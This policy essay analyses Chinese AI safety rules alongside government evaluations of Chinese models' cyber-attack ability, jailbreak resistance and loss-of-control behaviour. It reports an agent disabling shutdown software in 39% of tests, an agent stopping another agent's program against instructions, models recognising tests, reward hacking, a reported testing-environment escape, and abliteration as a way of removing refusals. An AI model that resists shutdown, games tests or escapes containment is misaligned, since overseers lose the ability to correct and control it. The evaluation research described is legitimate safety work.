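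Independent scorecards grade companies rather than models. No Chinese company reached the top three in the December *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. But the reviewers praised several practices that Chinese rules require, including content labelling and incident reporting, and noted that Z.ai had shared more about how it assesses risks.

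In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek a failing grade, along with America's xAI and France's Mistral. The index grades companies on indicators in several areas, including how they share information and whether they answered a survey, so a company with good safeguards can get a low grade if it discloses little.

No company scored above C- on existential safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Chinese companies disclose less than the leading American ones, but companies in both countries have backed away from voluntary promises.

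### Tests of cyber attack

Cyber attack is the severe risk with the best public evidence. In July 2026, the US institute CAISI and the British institute UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Testers count how many milestones it reaches, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. The other test is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

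| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench milestones | 24% | 32% | 57% (Mythos Preview, in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2) |
| Flaws that led to full control of the target | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Small differences in these scores mean little, since CAISI's report two weeks earlier listed GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench instead of 24%. The gap to the strongest American models is much too large for this variation to explain. Kimi K3's single success still shows that it can attack a small, poorly defended network from start to finish once it has a way in. A well-run company would be a harder target, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

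CAISI and its British counterpart switched off the outer safeguards of the American models to measure their full ability. Criminals using the public versions have to get past filters that block many attacks, while neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 refused to develop attacks during the tests. For an attacker without special access, the practical gap between Chinese and American models may therefore be much smaller than the table suggests.

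Testers also measure the gap in months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier overall in April 2026 (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). It later found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as an American model six months older, and about as good at cyber tasks as one four months older. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested that the gap could grow to nine.

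Britain's institute, UK AISI, has also studied this gap. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released. It tested them on narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and on full attacks against simulated networks. Using both kinds of test is useful because a model can be good at single steps but fail to complete a long attack.

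A lag of four to eight months gives regulators about that much warning, and few governments could draft a binding rule in that time. If a closed American model shows a dangerous new ability in January, a Chinese model that anyone can download might have it between May and September.

CAICT, a Chinese state-affiliated tester, found weaknesses in Chinese models similar to those found by American government tests, which invite suspicion because CAISI's mandate includes assessing the AI of adversaries. In 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models. By ChinAI's count, nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable.

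According to Concordia AI, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of CAICT's attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to trick them and only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. All these models are more than a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But CAICT, which organised the companies' safety pledge, has known since 2025 that many of the signatories' models could help attackers.

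### Biological questions and jailbreaks

There is much less public evidence on biological weapons. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test can show how willing a model is to answer but not whether it would help anyone make a weapon.

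GLM-5.2 was better at resisting manipulation. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious cyber requests, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public "jailbreaks", prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. It refused most of them both ways. It also resisted every publicly known attempt to hijack it while it worked as an agent, although it was hijacked sooner than American closed models when CAISI tailored the attacks to it.

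These results compare well with CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, from September 2025. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The two evaluations tested different developers' models with different questions, so they do not prove a general improvement, but they show that a Chinese open-weight model can have much better safeguards than DeepSeek's did.

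CAISI stated a criminal purpose in each of the 30 requests behind the good refusal scores, but an attacker could leave that out. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten attack-building tasks without a stated criminal purpose, the model never refused.

### Tests of loss of control

Concordia AI runs the broadest regular Chinese programme, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from several countries and gives each a risk index for cyber attack, biology, chemistry and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the first results, from the third quarter of 2025, showed that the highest index on record had risen over the previous year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyber attack and 17% for chemistry. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low, while cyber risk for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and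 MiniMax models peaked early and later fell.

By the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at the WAIC on 19 July and said the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of that rise could come from changes to the platform, because a new version can include harder or more realistic tests. The direction of the change agrees with the earlier results.

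The Beijing group Fangcun AI has published a more detailed test of a single model. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of an agent based on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In another task, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions forbade this.

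The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that the model switched off its safety controls to finish its task rather than to keep itself running. This is somewhat reassuring, since an operator can add the instruction that lowered the rate. If the operator forgot it, the agent would still switch off its controls more than a third of the time.

Fangcun also found that the model often seemed to recognise a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Recognising a test could lead a model to behave better because it is being watched, or to disable a shutdown program more readily because the scenario appears to have no real consequences.

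Containment has also failed outside planned tests of this kind. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the US Congress, wrote that Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment in August.

Chinese developers have admitted to milder incidents in their technical papers. Colville found descriptions of agents that exploited network access their closed test environments already allowed, and in some cases crashed a company's internal systems. The papers contain no reports of an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or damaging another organisation's systems. The companies choose what to include, so this is weak evidence that nothing worse has happened. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents do not require companies to inform the public, and many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy, so a Chinese incident like the Hugging Face break-in could remain secret for a long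 time.

The developers do not claim to have solved reward hacking. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that it is an inevitable result of training a model hard towards an imperfect goal. If that is right, better training alone will not remove the behaviour, so companies need to contain their agents and monitor them closely.

### How open weights change what a rule can achieve

As TC260 pointed out, a developer cannot recall or repair every copy of an open-weight model. A regulator's order to add filters or withdraw a model therefore works only while the company alone runs it.

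People can remove the safeguards from published weights by "abliteration", which means finding and suppressing the part of a model's internal activity that produces refusals. CAISI did not do this to GLM-5.2, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A Chinese rule that required good refusal scores would therefore mainly affect people who use the model as published. To get around the safeguards, a determined attacker would need some technical skill or a copy that somebody else had already altered.

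It is also hard to find out who has the weights. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is difficult to track. The committee was arguing for American alternatives, so it had reason to stress the danger, but open-weight models are inherently hard to track.

A rule on open models therefore has to take effect before release. It could require developers to test for dangerous abilities, remove weapons knowledge from training data, or withhold the weights. The proposed export licences would make companies report open releases in advance, but with automatic approval they would not be a safety check.

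Blocking the release of an open model achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one. Kimi K3 was different because it raised the open-weight record on the simulated network from step 11 to step 17. Regulators could concentrate on the few releases each year that extend what open models can do. They would need to test each candidate against the best existing open model. Several Chinese institutes could probably do this for cyber attack, but it would be much harder for biology.

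Open release also has safety benefits. Defenders can use the models. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models declined to help. Outsiders can also test the models without the developer's permission. Easy access to a tool does not make it effective. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* describes CAICT's warning about KawaiiGPT, a criminal chatbot that took under five minutes to install, but adds that another analysis found such tools technically underwhelming.

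Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials in Beijing did not see the models' open distribution as an unacceptable risk. This is plausible, but the officials may also have lacked test results showing otherwise. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out only four days before Moonshot's scheduled release of the weights.

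## Strategy or domestic priorities: the competing explanations

China could be leaving its most capable models without binding safety rules for different reasons, and a foreign negotiator would want to know which explanation is right. Officials might think the danger is remote, in which case worrying test results might change their minds. But if light rules are part of a plan to catch up with the United States, test results would matter less than what the United States offered in return for stricter rules. Public statements are the obvious place to start looking for evidence.

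### What officials said in 2026

Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC on 17 July is the most authoritative statement. China has held the conference since 2018, but this was the first time Xi attended, according to *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows* (ul Khaliq, 2026). In the official English version, *Full text* (Xinhua, 2026), Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (MIRI, 2026) quotes a more direct line from the speech, that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI is an American research institute that wants international limits on the most advanced AI.

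Xi warned about the risks of AI in the second of his four points, after one on innovation and open source. In the same point he also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about American restrictions on technology exports, including chips.

In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote for a mainly Chinese audience in a magazine that the CAC publishes. He listed six risks, the first being threats to political security. The others were cyber attacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology monopolies, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare. He did not list AI escaping human control. His examples of the political threat are rumours and harmful content that "hostile forces" spread with generated media and automated accounts, as China Daily reports.

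Chen came closest to discussing severe risks when he spoke about cyber attacks. The Straits Times reports that he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure. He was worried about foreigners using AI against China, not about a Chinese company losing control of its own model, but some of his remedies would help with both problems. He asked for a supervision platform with early warnings and for faster legislation on AI research and development as well as use. A law that covered research would go further than the Interim Measures, which exempt it.

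Chen's article came out on 13 September. The same day, the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, attacked an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had called for slower development of frontier models and for tighter controls on chip sales to China. The paper called this a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* (2026). ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU. de usar un “manual de Guerra Fría” contra su IA* (2026) lists the measures the paper objected to:

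- banning sales to China of powerful chips and the machines that make them
- acting against "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a more advanced one
- protecting the weights of American models better against theft

The last objection is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a stolen model is dangerous whoever steals it.

Yet the editorial argued that excluding China would make AI more likely to escape control, as NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports. The foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as fearmongering the next day, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), but that warning was about a Chinese lead in AI.

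The best Chinese criticism came from Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted in Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*. He pointed out that Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide would eventually require China's cooperation, but wants to widen the American lead first. A Chinese official could agree with everything Amodei wrote about loss of control and still reject those terms. The editorial is therefore good evidence of what Beijing would refuse, but it doesn't show much about how dangerous Beijing thinks AI is.

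### A think tank's ranking, and the worried scientists

The ranking of loss of control as a medium-to-low priority comes from a November 2025 report by CAICT, the think tank under MIIT. According to Concordia AI, CAICT weighed the severity of each harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology. It considered loss of control over very advanced AI extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. It gave data leaks from chatbots in certain industries a higher priority, medium, because they are likely, although less severe.

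Under this method, the danger's priority should rise as evidence accumulates. CAICT also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation, so it was not dismissing the danger. Its silence on biological, chemical and nuclear misuse is harder to understand, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed those risks.

CAICT also has the same reasons to care about safety as an industrial ministry. Its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), describes safety in the preface as a core to be built into the "flywheel" of development so that the industry can keep growing.

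Some Chinese scientists are far more alarmed. Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in the short and long term, and Andrew Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. MIRI collected these statements to show that China is willing to coordinate on AI, so they are not a representative sample of Chinese experts. Experts also disagree about legislation. Zhou Hui, a law scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who wants a comprehensive AI law soon, acknowledges that China's legal scholars have not agreed that the country needs one.

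Surveys could show how common such fears are, but the results would depend heavily on the wording. A question about whether AI is *anquan* could measure worries about fraud, leaks or job losses as easily as fear of losing control. Chen wrote that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, but people often use things they do not trust, so usage figures cannot replace opinion data.

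### How far official speech reveals motive

Official statements show what leaders want an audience to believe, not necessarily what they believe themselves. One way to test their sincerity is to compare what officials tell foreigners with what they tell people at home. Xi stressed human control in front of foreign delegations, while Chen left loss of control off his list for Chinese readers. These two examples alone would suggest that the talk of severe risks is meant for foreign audiences.

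But Chinese officials also raise the subject at home. The day after Chen's article appeared, TC260 released its third safety framework, with its examples of deceptive models, at a domestic event. Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong of the CAC had named five AI security challenges at a domestic press conference. 界面's report on her remarks, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), includes "loss of control" (失控) among its keywords. Chen's job may also explain his list, since a minister responsible for counterespionage can be expected to put hostile forces near the top.

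Official commentary on the 2025 framework supports two different but compatible motives. An expert interpretation issued with the document said the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad, according to an essay by Alex Colville for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language. The Straits Times describes an interpretation on the CAC's website that explained the principle of preventing loss of control as protection against threats to human survival.

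Silence is especially weak evidence in a country with censorship. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who breaks off a hopeful passage about a communist future because he fears it won't get past the censors. Liu expects AI to match his own specialist work within a year, but he keeps building it because other companies would do so anyway and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI widely. If a DeepSeek researcher withholds even hopeful remarks, officials are unlikely to publish their doubts about national AI policy.

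Statements that are awkward for the speaker deserve more weight. CAICT gained nothing abroad by ranking loss of control below chatbot leaks, so the ranking probably reflects what its analysts thought at the time. Xi's call for human control is weaker evidence because it carries no risk for him and almost every government says the same.

### The strategic explanation

Colville's essay makes the strategic case most directly. He starts with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which he reads as treating a stronger international position as the main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth. In 2018, Xi told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic lever" with a "lead goose effect", meaning that the first bird in the formation determines where the others fly.

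On the strategic explanation, China benefits from the forums because a country that helps write the rules can make sure its own companies already comply with them. Developing countries that train their officials in China and run Chinese systems are also more likely to accept Chinese standards later. In his WAIC speech, Xi promised AI application centres with six regional groups, from the African Union to BRICS, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. In *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, Ma (2026) took his presence as a sign that AI was becoming a pillar of geopolitical strategy. China also presents this ambition to its own citizens. In August, the theory page of the People's Daily published Chen Zhimin's *China's Threefold Path in Leading Global AI Governance* (2026).

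China also benefits from the contrast with Washington, which restricts chip sales and has been sceptical of global AI governance. The contrast has persuaded some foreign observers. Carr (2026), in *As US tech leaders call for rules on AI, China already has them*, made a point that Chinese diplomats could use. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* presents China's rules as a challenge to the assumption that global governance must begin with rules from the United States and its allies. Carr's headline is true of chatbots and labels but not of severe risks, which were much of what worried the American leaders.

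Light frontier rules at home are the other part of the strategy. They let Chinese developers release quickly and publish their weights, which helps them catch up and spreads their technology. According to Global Times figures that Asianet Newsable repeats, China's open-source models have passed 10 billion downloads. Colville argues that making these models safer would probably make them less accessible, and that Xi's promise in November 2025 to deepen open-source cooperation has made a reversal of that policy impossible. A reversal would be embarrassing, but it is not impossible, since the draft export list would already require licences for some open releases.

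The best objection to the strategic explanation is that a government seeking influence over global rules has a good reason to pass a frontier law. Europe's AI Act gets attention abroad because it is binding. Zhou Hui uses this argument for a Chinese AI law, which he considers crucial for influence over global rule-making. Supporters of the strategic explanation can answer that the few companies such a law would cover are the ones China needs in order to catch up. That is a fair answer, but it means that China's goals of shaping global rules and catching up conflict, and supporters have to explain why catching up takes priority.

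Strategic motives can also affect which risks officials talk about, even when the risks are real. China's 2025 arms control white paper mentioned AI in connection with chemicals but not biology. Concordia AI suggests that the drafters may have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had co-hosted with the international chemical weapons watchdog.

### The domestic-priorities explanation

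Singer, Elmgren and Guest, who wrote the Carnegie study of CnAISDA, give more weight to domestic priorities. In AI Frontiers, they conclude that frontier safety comes second to AI development and economic growth in both China's domestic policy and its diplomacy. Sheehan's account of how Chinese rules come about also supports the domestic explanation, because it starts with public debates and bureaucratic bargaining rather than foreign summits.

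China has a lot of growth to protect. Its core AI industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to official figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). Colville cites a State Council target of 70% AI penetration in society and the economy within two years. He says provincial governments have often ignored safety rules to meet Beijing's targets. In his example, a new self-driving car company's test vehicle ran over two pedestrians in Hunan despite existing standards. Colville uses this to argue that China puts national strategy before safety. The same evidence fits the domestic-priorities explanation at least as well, because a local official may overlook a safety rule to meet a growth target without considering the United States.

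On this explanation, China makes binding rules for problems that officials can already see or that threaten the Party. Rules already cover banned content, fraud and emotional dependence on chatbots. Chen's article fits this pattern because it puts political security first. Models that could help make a virus more contagious have no victims yet to demand action, and no single ministry would get the blame for ignoring the risk. A frontier rule would also require regulators of content, industry, biology and state security to cooperate, and each has its own authority to protect.

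Chinese officials and scholars usually describe the result as a balance between development and security. In a report on the news site Huanqiu, Zhao Peng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said the AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law reflected the coordination of the two. Yao Xu (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, similarly describes China's objective as seizing the opportunities of rapid progress while guarding against unchecked development. This reasoning could justify a strict frontier law or none at all, so it reveals little about motive.

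The strongest objection to the domestic-priorities explanation is that it leaves much of China's diplomacy unexplained. If severe risks seem distant, Xi did not need to raise human control with Trump, let alone found an international organisation. Part of the answer may be that WAICO's training and trade also serve economic growth. But selling Chinese AI abroad is both an economic and a geopolitical aim, so this answer makes the domestic-priorities explanation very similar to the strategic one.

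The evidence that officials see the danger as distant is also getting old, because CAICT made its ranking before the incidents of summer 2026. If the leadership now takes those incidents as seriously as TC260 does, the domestic-priorities explanation will soon have to rely on growth and ministerial rivalry alone to account for the missing rule.

### Soft standards first, binding rules later

A third view is that China has not finished making its rules. The authorities publish guidance, turn it into technical standards, see how companies cope, and then make the standards binding. This approach has advantages for a technology that changes every few months, because a recommendation that proves wrong is easier to withdraw than a law.

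Sheehan and Singer come closest to holding this view, and the labelling standards are the best precedent for it. The Straits Times described the non-binding Opinions on agents as a step from principles towards more specific rules.

The best counterargument is that China's main AI rules developed in the opposite order. The binding measures on generative AI came first, followed by the technical document and national standard that explained how to comply. MIIT's plan for humanoid robots also starts with a mandatory standard. When officials are worried enough, they impose a binding duty before working out the details.

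The soft-first view also needs a deadline, because without one, any missing rule can be explained as still to come. TC260 first wrote about loss of control and weapons in September 2024. If it publishes another edition in September 2027 and there are still no binding rules on either subject, the soft-first view will be hard to maintain for severe risks. It could still be right about agents' permissions and identities, where the standards work is more advanced.

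### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about how China should behave.

| Point | Strategic | Domestic priorities | Soft standards first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of rules | Soon after summits or moves by rivals | After new products, scandals or Party instructions at home | After guidance and trials, whatever happens abroad |
| Audience of documents | Foreign governments and customers | Chinese officials and companies | Chinese developers and standards experts |
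| Willingness to bear cost | High where it brings influence or protects technology, low where it slows catch-up | High for political control and social order, low for distant risks | Low at first, then rising |
| Leading bodies | Foreign and commerce ministries | The CAC, MIIT and the security agencies | TC260, followed by the CAC |
| Action when no foreigner is watching | Little on severe risks | Plenty on content and visible harm, little on severe risks | Quiet testing and drafting, including on severe risks |

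The last row is in principle the most informative, but it is also the hardest to check because outsiders mostly see what China publishes. Chinese-language notices and domestic inspections are the closest substitute. Even a complete record would not distinguish the strategic explanation from the domestic one on severe risks, since both predict that China does little about those risks behind the scenes. But it could strongly support the soft-first view, for example by showing that the CAC was already trying out tests for weapons-related risks during filings.

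The next table applies these predictions to specific cases. "Same" means the case fits all three explanations, so it cannot distinguish between them.

| Case | Point tested | Strategic | Domestic priorities | Soft standards first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, August 2023 | Timing | Poor fit: they came before the Bletchley summit | Good fit | Poor fit: the duty came before the standard |
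| CnAISDA's English-only website, 2025 | Audience | Good fit | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| Second safety framework, September 2025 | Audience | Partial fit: one official commentary mentions foreign trust | Good fit: released at a domestic event | Good fit |
| World Internet Conference, November 2025 | Audience | Poor fit: leaders had foreign guests but did not stress AI safety | Good fit | No clear prediction |
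| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Cost | Same | Same | Same |
| Warnings about the OpenClaw agent, early 2026 | Action without foreign attention | No clear prediction | Good fit | Good fit |
| Founding of WAICO, July 2026 | Leading bodies | Good fit: the foreign minister signed | Partial fit: training and trade help growth | No clear prediction |
| Draft AI export list, October 2026 | Cost | Good fit | Partial fit: some entries protect state security | Poor fit: registration became binding at once |
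| NDRC plan for incident disclosure, November 2026 | Timing | Same | Same | Same |
| Planned robot ethics standard, December 2026 | Cost | Poor fit | Good fit | Poor fit: mandatory from the start |
| No binding frontier rule so far | Cost | Same | Same | Same |

The CAC organises the World Internet Conference, where an expert committee published a report in 2025 on frontier risks, including threats to human survival. But Concordia AI found that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. If safety talk were mainly a way to impress foreigners, an international conference hosted by the CAC would have been a good occasion for it. Concordia AI concluded that experts, not top leaders, were driving the subject there.

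The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law doesn't show whether strategy or domestic priorities shaped China's rules. The legislature adopted it, but it contains no specific duties, and a strategist who wanted to protect developers, a ministry focused on growth or a regulator taking a cautious first step would each have left them out. The NDRC's plan doesn't settle the question either, because the agreement with Washington, the summer's incidents or years of guidance could each explain it.

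The domestic-priorities explanation has clearly the most good fits, but that count is misleading because most of the cases are domestic rules, which domestic politics was always likely to explain well. The strategic explanation does best on WAICO, CnAISDA and exports, which would have carried more weight in a list of diplomatic events. The domestic-priorities explanation is also the vaguest of the three. Almost any Chinese rule can be traced after the fact to growth, stability or a ministry's ambitions, so a good fit is only weak evidence for it.

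The last row is the biggest difficulty because all three explanations predict the absence of a frontier rule, which is the fact they are meant to explain. Supporters of one explanation sometimes cite this absence as proof, but it cannot show which explanation is right.

A new rule could better distinguish the strategic explanation from the domestic one. If China required companies to test for loss of control before any American concession, and enforced the requirement through a Chinese agency with little publicity abroad, the strategic explanation would be harder to defend. AI Frontiers proposes a related test, in which a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence than its meetings abroad that the leadership was concentrating on frontier risks.

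### Would binding rules make China more credible abroad?

Some advocates of Chinese frontier rules argue that the rules would strengthen China's position in the forums. China keeps asking other countries to cooperate on AI safety, while its own leading developers publish very few tests for severe risks. American officials can easily counter these appeals by asking what China requires of DeepSeek, but that response would no longer work if China had a binding rule.

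The argument depends on how easily a government could send the same signal without being serious about severe risks. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is serious about them. A serious government would sign an international declaration perhaps 95% of the time, and one that only wanted good publicity perhaps 90% of the time. China's signature should raise the official's estimate from 30% to just 31%.

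A rule that could delay a flagship model is stronger evidence that a government is serious than a declaration is, because an unserious government would be less willing to risk the delay. If, to use invented figures, a serious government would pass such a rule half the time and an unserious one 10% of the time, an observer who thought there was a 30% chance that China was serious would raise that estimate to 68% after it passed the rule. One such rule could therefore do more for China's reputation than several more declarations.

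Rivals could still discount the rule, saying that Beijing had passed it for show and would exempt favoured companies. An official who thought an unserious government would pass such a rule 40% of the time would raise their estimate that Beijing is serious only to 35%. China's unpublished licensing decisions and CAICT's anonymous test results encourage this suspicion, because outsiders might not know if the CAC waived a failed test.

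Some of China's rivals would not slow their own AI companies even if they believed that China's rules were slowing Chinese ones. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", NDTV reports, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that nothing else would matter if China took the lead, according to ABC Color. American officials who think this way would welcome a rule that slowed Chinese companies.

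Existing American restrictions would also limit the benefits. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a founding member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Non-commercial contact is still legal, but AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage it. Chinese testers might therefore struggle to find American colleagues willing to review even excellent results.

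The objection is strong against a rule that exists only on paper but weaker against one that outsiders can check, and China's open-weight strategy would make checking easier. If a rule banned the release of models that could complete a certain kind of cyber attack, foreign institutes, which already run such tests, could download the next Chinese model and test it themselves. A few releases that passed would be better evidence than repeated assurances from the CAC, while one bad failure would show that the rule was a sham. Checking models that a company kept to itself would require inspections or some other form of access.

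China would not have to convince the whole US government. According to NDTV, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down as well. A Chinese rule would not make him drop his support for chip controls, but it would make it easier for him to argue in Washington for slowing down. Countries in neither camp may be easier to persuade, since they have less at stake in who leads.

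Chinese experts could also explain a rule through existing channels. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. In the centre's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), Xiao Qian argues that China and the United States should not neglect AI safety as a subject for cooperation. Participants could describe how the tests work and which results would stop a release, details that rarely fit into a summit statement.

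Credibility is only one reason for a rule, and a fairly uncertain one. Hundreds of millions of people in China use AI products, and a dangerous model released there could harm them whether or not the rules gave China more credibility in Washington.
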